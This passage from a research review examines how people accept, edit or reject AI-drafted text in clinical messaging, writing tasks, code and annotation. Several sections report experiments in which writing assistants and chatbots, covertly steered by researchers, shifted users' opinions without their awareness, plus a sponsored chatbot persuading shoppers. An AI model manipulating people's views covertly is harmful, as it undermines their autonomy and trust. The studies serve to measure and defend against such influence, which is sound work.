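Participants in Fu's experiment sent the draft without edits in 31 of 120 replies (26%) and deleted it completely in only two. Clinicians in Wisconsin, by contrast, rarely sent a draft unedited. Fu's participants had no real constituents to answer to, and readers rated even unedited GPT-3 replies slightly higher than replies people wrote themselves (0.62 against 0.57), so the participants had little reason to write their own.

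In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang found that professionals edited even less. In early 2023 they gave 453 marketers, consultants, managers and other graduates two writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half were told to sign up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time of 27 minutes by 40% and raised grades by 0.45 standard deviations.

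Most people in the group with access to ChatGPT changed its output very little. In that group, 33% said they had submitted the first output unedited and 53% said they had edited it. Those who edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting, and most of them for two minutes or less. An earlier working paper, Noy and Zhang (2023), put the unedited share even higher, at 68%. The later figure is the one to use, but such a large revision is a reason to be careful with self-reports of editing.

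Participants were probably sensible to leave the text alone, since people who spent longer editing didn't get better grades, and ChatGPT users scored no higher than its unedited output. They had a reason to improve the text, because they could earn up to $14 extra for quality. But the tasks required no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. In the earlier model, the loss from sending a draft unread was close to zero.

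People are more selective when a tool is part of their ordinary work. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines a tool that drafts cover letters on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for contract work. After its launch in April 2023, 64.6% of eligible users tried it, but they used it for only 16.8% of all cover letters, which is close to the early rates for clinical drafts.

The best evidence from real work is a large field experiment reported in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025). An online labour market offered AI first drafts of job adverts to a random group of employers. Those employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job. Their adverts were more generic and less informative, and the extra posts did not lead to more hires.

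An earlier version, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), reports that employers offered a draft were 20% more likely to post a job but 18% less likely to hire anyone for a job they posted, so the total number of hires hardly changed (1.20 × 0.82 ≈ 0.98). The drafts may not explain all of the blandness, because some of the extra adverts came from employers who were less serious about hiring and might have written vaguer adverts anyway.

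The problem persists with newer models. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that took no side. But people chose how much to use the model, so this comparison isn't randomised. Those with no strong opinion may have been the most willing to let it write the essay.

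The same researchers also had three newer models revise 86 student essays from 2021, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, even when instructed to fix only the grammar. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit said instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. Someone skimming the corrected text could easily miss the reversal.

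These revisions are a model's proposals and don't show what a person would accept, but people may do little to undo such changes. In *Who Owns the Text* (2026), AI assistance raised the AI's share of the text by about 30 percentage points and reduced editing. Personalising the assistance added only about five points more.

### Why more prose than code survives

*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest contrast between prose and code. In prose, 92.8% of the characters that the AI inserted survived to the final document, while in programming only 13.7% of accepted completions survived intact. The two figures measure different things in different groups of people, so they don't show that writers accept AI text uncritically while programmers check it.

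Davalos and Zhang reanalysed older data on prose and code. The prose data come from CoAuthor, a collection of 1,447 sessions in which 63 paid writers composed stories and essays and could ask GPT-3 for suggestions. Bui and colleagues report that these writers accepted 72.3% of the suggestions they requested but wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves. The code data come from RealHumanEval, which has records of 243 programmers doing short tasks in a lab-style setting. These programmers accepted 589 of 5,204 completions, or about 11%.

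CoAuthor recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could follow each character. Because RealHumanEval saved the code only every 15 to 45 seconds, the researchers instead cut each suggestion of at least 40 characters into overlapping 20-character runs and looked for those runs in the final version.

This measure is much stricter than counting characters. If someone accepts a 60-character suggestion and changes one character in the middle, 59 of the 60 characters remain, or 98%. But 20 of the suggestion's 41 overlapping runs include the changed character, so only 51% of the runs remain and the suggestion no longer counts as intact.

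The stricter measure probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Programmers discarded 62.2% of the completions they accepted, so even if they had kept every character of the rest, and all the suggestions were equally long, the figure for code would be only about 38%. The true figure could be higher if some of the "discarded" code was only lightly changed, because renaming a variable that appears throughout a suggestion can break almost every run of unchanged text.

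The researchers' first explanation for the rest is that programmers get feedback from running their code, while story writers have no similar way to test a weak sentence. Feedback probably matters, but the programmers may also have accepted code to inspect it, as programmers seem to do in everyday work.

The writers may also have kept suggestions because they had chosen them carefully. They had asked for the suggestions, which were short (at most 30 tokens, or roughly 20 words). They also paused for a median of 2.8 seconds after accepting one, compared with 0.14 seconds between ordinary keystrokes. They may have spent that time reading the text carefully or thinking about what to write next.

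Active choice alone can't explain why people keep suggested text, because programmers also had to choose their suggestions. They discarded 81.1% of the code they copied from a chat window, and none of it survived fully intact, even though copying code takes at least as much deliberate choice as accepting a suggested sentence. Longer passages are harder to keep intact, but that doesn't explain why programmers discarded most of the code.

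The writers also revised little of their own text. They kept 90.4% of the characters they had typed themselves, only slightly less than the 92.8% they kept of the AI's. The high rate for AI text seems to reflect people writing a short story for pay, with no reason to polish it, more than special trust in the AI.

People can discard suggested prose too, as they do in clinical messaging. More than half of the Dutch clinicians' replies that began with the draft ended up below the study's overlap cut-off, even though no compiler tested them. The stakes, and whether the writer already knows what to say, may matter as much as whether the text is prose or code.

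Researchers could test the feedback explanation by letting half the programmers in a group run their code and asking the other half to submit it without running it. If feedback is the main cause, the second half should keep much more of the AI's code. Researchers could do the same with prose by giving some writers a tool that flags factual errors.

Davalos and Zhang mainly wanted to see whether the timing of edits can reveal that students have handed their work over to AI. Their software almost perfectly recognised sessions in which someone pasted nearly the whole text and then edited it lightly, and it misclassified at most 0.5% of real sessions. But the researchers simulated the pasted sessions themselves, so real students might be harder to catch. The software was much worse at telling ordinary AI use from work with little or no AI. A writer who accepts one sentence after another without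 thinking would look much like one who considers each one.

### Anchoring and agreement

Retention also counts suggestions that match what the writer was about to write anyway. A comparison with unaided writers shows how common that is.

The caption experiment is the clearest example. Even when the keyboard showed no suggestions, 55% of the words in a caption were ones it had predicted. With constant suggestions, the figure was 61%. The suggestions therefore added only about six percentage points, and people would have written most of the predicted words anyway.

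When the AI supplies a full draft, as in the clinical messages, most of the shared wording must come from the AI. Researchers therefore also need to compare the content of assisted and unaided texts, as Agarwal and colleagues did with foods and festivals. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that suggested topics appeared in people's essays even after accounting for text they had accepted directly.

People shown AI text may write differently from unaided writers because the text anchors them, or because using it saves work. Part of Noy and Zhang's experiment helps separate these explanations. After the second task, they let some participants who had ChatGPT revise what they had written without it for the first task. Only 19% replaced their text with ChatGPT's version, and another 17% used ChatGPT to edit it.

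By contrast, 80% of the group with access had used ChatGPT for a new task. Far fewer wanted its text once they had their own, which suggests that much of its appeal was that it saved them from writing. But the comparison can't separate this reason from others, because by then their own text was also the default, and they may have been tired of the study or attached to what they had written.

Even when writers say that AI text reflects their views, it can give readers a different impression of them than their own writing does. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. They generally said that the assisted text reflected their views, and they preferred it to their own. But about 10,000 readers rated the writers, on a scale from 0 to 100, as 7.8 points more confident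 and 4.5 points more extreme when they had used AI.

Writers whose own text scored near the bottom for confidence gained 18.3 points, while those near the top gained 2.6. Part of that gap may be regression to the mean, since a writer who scores unusually low on one paragraph tends to score higher on the next. The average shift is harder to attribute to this effect, because each writer is compared with themselves.

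These writers may have agreed with every sentence and still given readers a different impression than their own words would have. Whether the AI text also changed what they believed is a separate question. In the same way, a doctor who sincerely approves a draft may still be sending firmer advice than they would have written.

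## Experiments on whether suggestions change opinions

People may approve of AI text because it matches what they already thought, or because working with it has changed their minds. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have steered writing assistants towards one side of an issue and then asked writers for their own opinions. In the main experiments, opinions moved towards the assistant's side, although most participants thought the suggestions were balanced. The shifts were modest, and researchers measured them soon after participants finished writing.

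### Posts about social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A randomly chosen third wrote without suggestions. The others saw ghost text from GPT-3 about 1.5 seconds after they paused, and could accept it one word at a time. Half of them saw suggestions arguing that social media is good, and the other half saw suggestions arguing that it is bad.

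To steer GPT-3 toward one side, the researchers put a hidden instruction before the participant's text. If the participant argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions tended to take that side too, so the researchers added another instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Judges checked a sample of the suggestions and found that 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended side.

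Independent judges, 500 in total, labelled each sentence in the posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. In posts written without an assistant, 28% of sentences argued that it is good and 38% that it is bad. Each assistant roughly doubled the likelihood that a sentence supported the view it promoted. This estimate comes from a logistic regression, so it probably means that the odds doubled. That would raise the share of sentences arguing that social media is good from 28% to about 44%. On a scale from "bad" to "good", each assistant moved the posts about 0.5 standard deviations towards that view.

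The effect on people's opinions was less than half as large. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Some people may have written things they didn't fully believe. One survey question is also a cruder measure than a whole post, which could make the effect on opinions look smaller than it was.

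Haste explains part of the effect on the posts. The researchers paid $1.50 for about six minutes' work, and participants who finished writing in under 160 seconds leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. Those who took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.34 standard deviations, but participants chose how long to spend, so slower writers may also have had firmer views.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. Only 10% of those who agreed with that side, and 30% of those who disagreed, said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. The researchers grouped participants by asking them after the task what they had thought before it. The assistant also shifted these answers, by 0.14 standard deviations, perhaps because some participants remembered their new opinion as their old one.

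### Five more topics

Four of the same researchers also worked on a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances*. The team ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total and preregistered both, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and others saw pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose. On a five-point scale, those who had seen the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the pro-testing position than those who had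 written unaided.

On this scale, 1 means no, 3 means not sure and 5 means yes. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved one step, for example from "not sure" to leaning towards yes, or that a few people moved a long way.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant ran on GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, from Science News, gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view" and the AI added that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

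The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on memory. People who used the assistant moved from their earlier position towards the one its suggestions favoured, while those who wrote unaided did not. This is stronger evidence than that from the social media experiment, and it covers topics on which many people already have firm views.

Again, most people were unaware of the influence. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had affected their thinking.

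### A list of arguments compared with suggestions

In the first experiment, another group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. Their attitudes moved less than those of people who saw suggestions as they wrote. Both groups received the AI's arguments for the same side, so this comparison separates the effect of showing people arguments as they write from the effect of the arguments themselves. The difference is an effect of presentation, but on opinions rather than acceptance.

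Seeing suggestions while writing differs from reading them in a list in several ways at once. The suggestions appear while people are deciding what to say and keep appearing until they finish, so the latest ones are still fresh in their minds when the survey begins. People may see the same argument several times in different words. Each suggestion continues the sentence they have just typed, and if they accept it, the argument becomes part of their own essay. People can also skim a list more easily than they can ignore text at the cursor.

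Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant had more influence partly because it led people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate this cause from timing or repetition. The abstract of an earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, makes only the more cautious claim that the added information does not fully explain the influence.

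A better test would pair participants. One would write with suggestions, and the other would see the same sentences at the same moments in a side panel but be unable to insert them. If both participants' opinions shifted equally, the shift would not depend on inserting the text.

### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of the people with an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words. Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports the same for people who used none of the suggested text across the topics. Williams-Ceci was less definite when she told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which could describe an average that counts everyone. But if the 30% hadn't shifted at all, the others would have had to shift by about 0.7 points on average for the overall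 average to be half a point.

These participants chose not to accept anything, so they may have differed from the others from the start. In the social media experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same happened here, those who accepted nothing began further from the AI's position, and comparing them with all the unaided writers would understate how far they moved.

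Even people who accepted no suggestions had to read at least part of a suggestion to decide they didn't want it, and they could still use its idea in their own words, as *Reactive Writers* suggests some people did in the social media experiment. A usage log wouldn't record this influence.

### Why opinions might shift

The simplest explanation is that the arguments in the suggestions persuade people. Someone who had never thought about the Eighth Amendment might find it a good reason to oppose the death penalty. If so, a list of the same arguments should change opinions about as much as the suggestions do, provided people read it properly.

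Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that persuasion alone explains why posts leaned towards the assistant's side. They expected persuasion to be gradual, but the posts leaned that way from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, because participants could read one of the assistant's arguments before they finished that sentence. The posts also don't measure what participants believed at that point.

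People may also infer their opinion from what they have written. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm view work out what they think partly by looking at their own behaviour. Someone who has written four sentences in favour of standardized tests may conclude that they support them. In cognitive dissonance, a related theory, people change their stated opinion to avoid contradicting what they wrote. This should matter most for people who initially held the opposite view.

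Suggestions may also keep writers from looking for their own reasons while they judge the AI's. The AI's reason may then come to mind more easily when the survey asks for their view. Williams-Ceci mentions a similar idea called biased scanning. Query theory is also similar, and explains default effects by the order in which people consider reasons.

The explanations make different predictions about the two results:

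| Explanation | People who accept no text | People who read a list before writing |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments persuade people | Shift | Shift as much as with suggestions |
| People infer their view from their own text | Shift only if they repeat the ideas in their own words | Shift less |
| Suggestions displace people's own thinking | Shift | Shift less |
| **Reported result** | Shifted | Shifted less |

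Displaced thinking fits both results most easily, but the other two explanations are still possible. People may have skimmed the list, and those who accepted no suggestions may have paraphrased the AI's ideas. All three processes could also occur together.

Researchers could test displaced thinking directly by asking people to write down their own reasons before any suggestions appear. If displaced thinking is the main cause of the shift in opinion, this step should remove most of the shift, but a new and convincing argument should still persuade people. Mor Naaman, a researcher on both studies, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

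### Why warnings failed

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in participants' opinions. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings had helped people resist misinformation.

Warnings worked much better in conversations with chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss a political topic with a model that tried to change their opinion. Some first read a short notice that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasize one side of an issue. This kind of warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. Telling people which side the model would take made no measurable difference.

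One reason for the contrast may be that people treat a chatbot's argument as somebody else's and can discount it once they know the chatbot is trying to persuade them. A writer who has accepted or rephrased a suggestion sees the argument in their own essay, and a warning about the AI may not make them doubt what they have written.

The timing of a warning could also matter. People who are busy writing may forget a warning they read at the start, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether it needs to appear alongside the suggestions. A warning after the task comes too late to affect the essay, and it helps only if people believe that the bias influenced them, which most did not.

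The warning's wording may also have been too weak. Science News compares it to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Such a notice gives readers little reason to resist an argument against the death penalty that is one-sided but contains no mistakes. But Naaman told Scientific American that the team had said outright that the AI would be biased, and "nothing helped".

The warnings may also have helped a little without the experiment detecting it, because its 1,097 participants were spread over several groups and four topics. Even with 1,216 participants in Orchinik and Rand's second study, the effect of the general warning narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Williams-Ceci says the warnings made no "dent" in the shift, which suggests an estimate near zero, but a modest benefit is hard to rule out with the experiment's sample size.

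Warnings don't always work well in chat either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted sponsored products. A "Sponsored" label and a briefing lowered its persuasion rate only from about 61% to 55.5%. Training people may work better than a label. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that participants became less susceptible to persuasion by AI after about 15 minutes of playing the role of a language model being trained. Neither their self-reported knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the improvement.

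### Evidence from another team

Most of the evidence on whether inline suggestions change opinions comes from one group of researchers, so independent tests are valuable. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, asked 672 people to evaluate two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. The AI assistant's suggestions about John were always neutral, while those about Jennifer included stereotypically male traits such as "analytical", stereotypically female traits such as "supportive", or neutral traits.

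Participants who saw the male-typed suggestions rated Jennifer as more competent, chose her as leader and offered her a higher salary. But they were less willing to work with her. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may have penalized her for not fitting a stereotype of women as warm and caring.

This is evidence that suggestions affect judgements as well as wording. However, participants had no earlier opinion of Jennifer, so their views of her were probably easier to change than views on the death penalty. Some may also have taken "analytical" as information about her rather than as a word they could use.

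### Assistants that nobody has steered

Researchers deliberately biased the assistants in both the social media experiment and its successor. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to test whether such influence is possible. They argue that ordinary models also favour some opinions, even if nobody intended it, and that companies or political groups could steer them on purpose. But the size of the effect with a strongly biased assistant is a poor estimate of the effect with an ordinary one.

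Without repeated instructions, GPT-3 tended to continue whatever argument the writer had already made. Ordinary completions might therefore strengthen people's existing opinions instead of pulling everyone towards one side. An experiment that measured only the average opinion could miss this effect, because supporters and opponents would move in opposite directions and their shifts would cancel out.

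There is some evidence from conversations that an AI can shift opinions without being told to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compared voice chats with a control group, using an opinion scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). A model steered towards "not far enough" moved opinions by 0.96 points in that direction, and one steered the other way moved them by 0.38. A model with no assigned side moved them by 0.37 points towards "not far enough". A voice chat is very different from a suggestion at the cursor, so this doesn't show that ordinary autocomplete has the same effect.

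Another limitation is that the participants in the social media experiment were online workers writing for pay, with no real readers to answer to. People who write under their own name may read suggestions more carefully, although plenty of real posts are written just as hurriedly. A doctor's opinion on a treatment is also likely to be harder to change than most people's opinions on fracking, so the results may not apply to clinical drafts. The assistants also ran on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now obsolete.

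### Everyday use and persistence

The best evidence on everyday use comes from a chatbot rather than a writing assistant. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally in the conversation. After eight weeks, that group's opinions had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

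The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned. That rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who received the intended argument changed their opinions by only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a whole conversation.

Inline suggestions partly avoid this problem, since someone writing about the death penalty has already raised the subject. However, most people write routine messages far more often than essays on public policy, so a biased assistant's average effect in daily use is probably much smaller than the half-point shift in the experiment.

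In a pilot for the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either argued that social media benefits mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the shift in the 2023 writing experiment. The effect faded to 0.10 three weeks later. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the one-sided instruction, it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

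If the effect of inline suggestions fades at a similar rate, writing a single essay with them would have little lasting influence on the writer's opinions. An assistant that people use every day could renew the effect before it disappears, but the weekly surveys in the basic income experiment showed no clear sign that opinions shifted further over time.

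## Experiments that vary the quality of the draft

To test whether people accept AI text only because it is good, researchers can present better and worse text in the same way and compare how much of each people accept. They can also have one group correct a machine's draft and another start from scratch, then check both groups' finished work for the machine's mistakes. In these studies, people generally accept more of the better text and reject text that is obviously wrong. They are much worse at spotting flaws that require information from outside the text, such as how urgent a patient's symptom is.

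### Programmers with stronger and weaker models

Davalos and Zhang studied how much accepted code survives using data from *The RealHumanEval*, an experiment that varied the model. In it, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned programmers to work without AI, with ghost text or with a chat window. The ghost text looked the same in every group but came from one of three models: a small CodeLlama, a larger CodeLlama or GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored highest on standard coding tests and the small CodeLlama lowest.

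| Model | Ghost-text suggestions accepted | Average time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b (small) | 9% | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b (larger) | 5% | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds shorter |

(Programmers without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. The times combine people who used ghost text with people who used chat.)

Programmers accepted GPT-3.5's suggestions three times as often as the larger CodeLlama's, so the choice of model clearly affects acceptance when the presentation stays the same. But acceptance did not simply rise with the model's ability. The larger CodeLlama had the lowest acceptance rate, although its users seemed to work faster than those with the smaller CodeLlama.

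Mozannar and colleagues conclude that acceptance is a poor guide to productivity. Their evidence is suggestive but weak, because each group had only about 25 to 35 people. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance (p = 0.19), and so could the 64 seconds the larger model seemed to save (p = 0.12). None of the models measurably changed how many tasks people completed.

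Programmers' comments help explain the larger CodeLlama's low acceptance rate. When the researchers asked how the assistant could improve, 54% of the replies about the larger model's ghost text mentioned a lack of context, compared with 32% for the small model and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some suggestions were unrelated to the code above them or were in the wrong programming language, which programmers can see quickly. But accepted suggestions from the larger model were more likely to remain unchanged over the next minute than those from the small one. The larger model may have produced many useless suggestions and a few good ones, which would lower its acceptance rate without lowering its retention.

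Schrijver's master's thesis, *Beyond Acceptance Rates*, looked for a link between quality and acceptance in everyday work, using data from about 26,000 users of JetBrains code editors. Schrijver compared acceptance rates for suggestions from the company's AI Assistant in Python, Java and TypeScript with GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for those languages on a code-completion benchmark. Java came first on both measures. But the model reproduced the missing code exactly in 15.7% of Python tests and 14.2% of TypeScript tests, while the acceptance rate was about 30% higher in TypeScript than in Python.

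Schrijver found no real correlation between benchmark scores and acceptance rates, but three programming languages are far too few to rule one out. The benchmark scores may not reflect the assistant's own performance, and Python programmers may accept suggestions more or less readily than TypeScript programmers.

The thesis also compares AI Assistant with a second JetBrains tool, which runs on a smaller model and completes only one line at a time. Users accepted the smaller model's suggestions more often in most programming languages. A single line is quicker to check than a block of code and has less room for a mistake, so people may accept a weaker model's suggestions more often when they are shorter. The tools may also differ in when they offer a suggestion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

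### Code that works but is not secure

Running a suggestion shows a programmer whether it works, but not whether it is secure. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks that involved security. They randomly assigned 33 of them to use Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. On four of the five tasks, people with Codex were less likely to write a secure solution than those without it.

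In one task, participants wrote code to add a student's name and age to a database. Codex often wrote code that pasted the name straight into the database command, which lets an attacker type a command in place of a name. This weakness appeared in the code submitted by 36% of participants who had the assistant and 7% of those who didn't. The code works for ordinary names, so a programmer won't notice the problem unless they think about who else might use the code.

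Testing can even give false reassurance, because running code exposes only the kinds of mistake that the programmer tests for. In a message-signing task, one participant wrote tests for the AI's code, saw it pass and submitted it, although it was insecure.

Participants readily rejected output that was plainly unsuitable. When they asked for C code, Codex often produced JavaScript, and nobody copied its output directly for that task.

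Security experience also made a difference on some tasks. In the database task, participants without it copied 25.3% of the AI's outputs, compared with 6.7% for those with it. In the message-signing task, the two groups copied about equally often (15.0% and 16.7%). Perry and colleagues also found that 87% of secure answers differed substantially from the closest AI output. This could mean that people have to correct the AI's code to make it secure, or that people who know more about security rewrite more.

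Participants with the assistant did not realize what they had missed, and tended to be more confident that their answers were secure than participants without it. The size of the harm is less certain. Only 14 people worked without AI, and the overall effect across the five tasks narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which AI suggestions led to only about 10% more security bugs in C code. Codex is long obsolete, so these rates are not a guide to current tools.

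### Oncologists who edited GPT-4 drafts

Doctors may face a similar problem with drafted replies, because a draft can read well and still be wrong for a particular patient. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, six radiation oncologists first wrote their own replies to 100 messages from invented cancer patients, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them acceptable to send. Each doctor handled 26 messages in each stage, so many messages went to two doctors.

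The doctors also rated the unedited drafts. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the researchers worked, 58% were acceptable without editing. But in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the doctors thought the draft risked severe harm, and in one (0.6%), death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the patient's situation was, or didn't make the urgency clear.

The doctors therefore recognised some dangerous drafts, but the researchers had asked them specifically about harm, a question they would not be asked when using the software in a busy clinic. The ratings also apply to the drafts before editing, so they don't measure how many dangerous messages patients would have received.

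The doctors' edited replies stayed close to the drafts in length and content. The drafts averaged 169 words, the edited replies 160, and replies written without a draft 34. Two other physicians sorted the content into ten categories, such as education and instructions to come in for an examination. On these categories, the edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts (p = 0.81), but they did differ from the replies written without a draft (p < 0.0001).

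GPT-4's drafts contained more patient education, self-care advice and plans for what to do if things got worse than the handwritten replies did. They were less likely to include instructions to come in or an account of what the doctor would do next. Since the edited replies resembled the drafts overall, the doctors probably left out some instructions that they would have given without a draft.

Agreement between doctors who answered the same message also rose, from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is an improvement only if the draft's advice is good, because two doctors who follow a draft that misjudges the urgency will make the same mistake.

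All the doctors wrote by hand first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to the difference. More importantly, the researchers told them to edit the draft, whereas clinicians in most hospital deployments usually ignored drafts. The simulation therefore overstates how much drafts would change a typical inbox, but it is useful evidence of what may happen once a doctor clicks "start with draft".

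Clinicians can tell better drafts from worse ones when asked to rate them. In the blinded comparison by Cao and colleagues, they rated the quality of Epic's drafts at an average of 2.95 out of 5 and the newer systems' drafts above 4.2. It is less clear whether clinicians use better drafts more often in practice, since use rose after prompts were improved in New York but not among physicians in Wisconsin.

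### Translators and annotators who correct a machine

Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, hired 48 professional translators to translate 27 sentences from English Wikipedia articles into Arabic, French or German. The text box was empty for some sentences and contained a Google Translate version for others. Translators could submit that version unchanged, edit it or delete it, so it was a true default.

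The drafts saved time and improved quality in all three languages. Translators who started from a draft typed less and paused for longer than those who had not seen one. Their translations were also closer to Google's wording, but raters who compared pairs of translations of the same sentence still tended to prefer them.

In one sentence, Google had translated "train of thought" into French word for word, and the translator replaced it with the French idiom, which literally means "thread of thought". Any fluent French speaker would notice this mistake, and a translator who doubts a phrase can check the English sentence beside it. An oncologist editing a draft, however, may have to think of a risk that neither the patient nor the AI has mentioned.

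The experiment gives less evidence about errors that depend on the rest of a document. Translators could not see the full text, and the raters judged one sentence at a time, so neither group had much chance to notice a term translated two ways in the draft.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tracked which machine errors remain after human review. They studied people who label the grammar of sentences, often by correcting the output of a program called a parser. In one example, a parser labeled "help" in "you need help" as a verb, and the reviewer changed it to a noun and the object of "need".

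Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, the researchers randomly chose one student to label it from scratch and a second to review that work. Two more students each reviewed the output of a different parser. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels, so this part of the experiment compared better and worse drafts presented in the same way.

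The reviewers responded to the quality of the draft. They left the full grammatical label unchanged for about 95% of words when another student had written the draft, and for 88% to 89% when a parser had. But the parsers still influenced them. Labels that people wrote from scratch, once reviewed, differed from the parsers' labels on about 18 words in every 100, while people who corrected a parser's draft changed only 11 or 12.

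These reviewers were experienced, and they had to mark each word on the form as approved or corrected so that they wouldn't pass over mistakes. Even so, when the final versions differed, a fifth student who did not know their sources preferred the human-based one in 57% to 64% of cases.

The harm came mainly from mistakes that only one parser had made. When a reviewer had approved a label that appeared in neither the other parser's output nor the human-based version, the judge preferred the human-based label in 74% to 85% of cases. When both parsers had produced the same label, the judge preferred the human-based one in only 52% to 58% of cases, close to chance. Many of those shared labels may have been acceptable alternatives. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest giving people a draft only where several parsers agree, and having them label the rest from scratch.

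A better draft may avoid the problem. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found that a high-accuracy parser's output made annotators faster and more consistent without reducing the quality of their work. By contrast, the parsers in the 2016 experiment were trained on ordinary web text but used on essays containing learners' mistakes, so reviewers had many more errors to catch.

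### Labels suggested by language models

Unlike most grammar corrections, many labels are a matter of judgement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked online workers to label 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, choosing from 20 labels such as mistrust of vaccines or not wanting to get the virus. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted among the answers.

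Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had produced. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. The share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five workers was 8% without suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

Majority votes make the change look larger than it was for each person. If each of five workers independently had a 45% chance of choosing a label, a majority would choose it about 41% of the time. At 70%, a majority would choose it about 84% of the time. A 25-point rise in individual choices could therefore produce a 43-point rise in majority votes.

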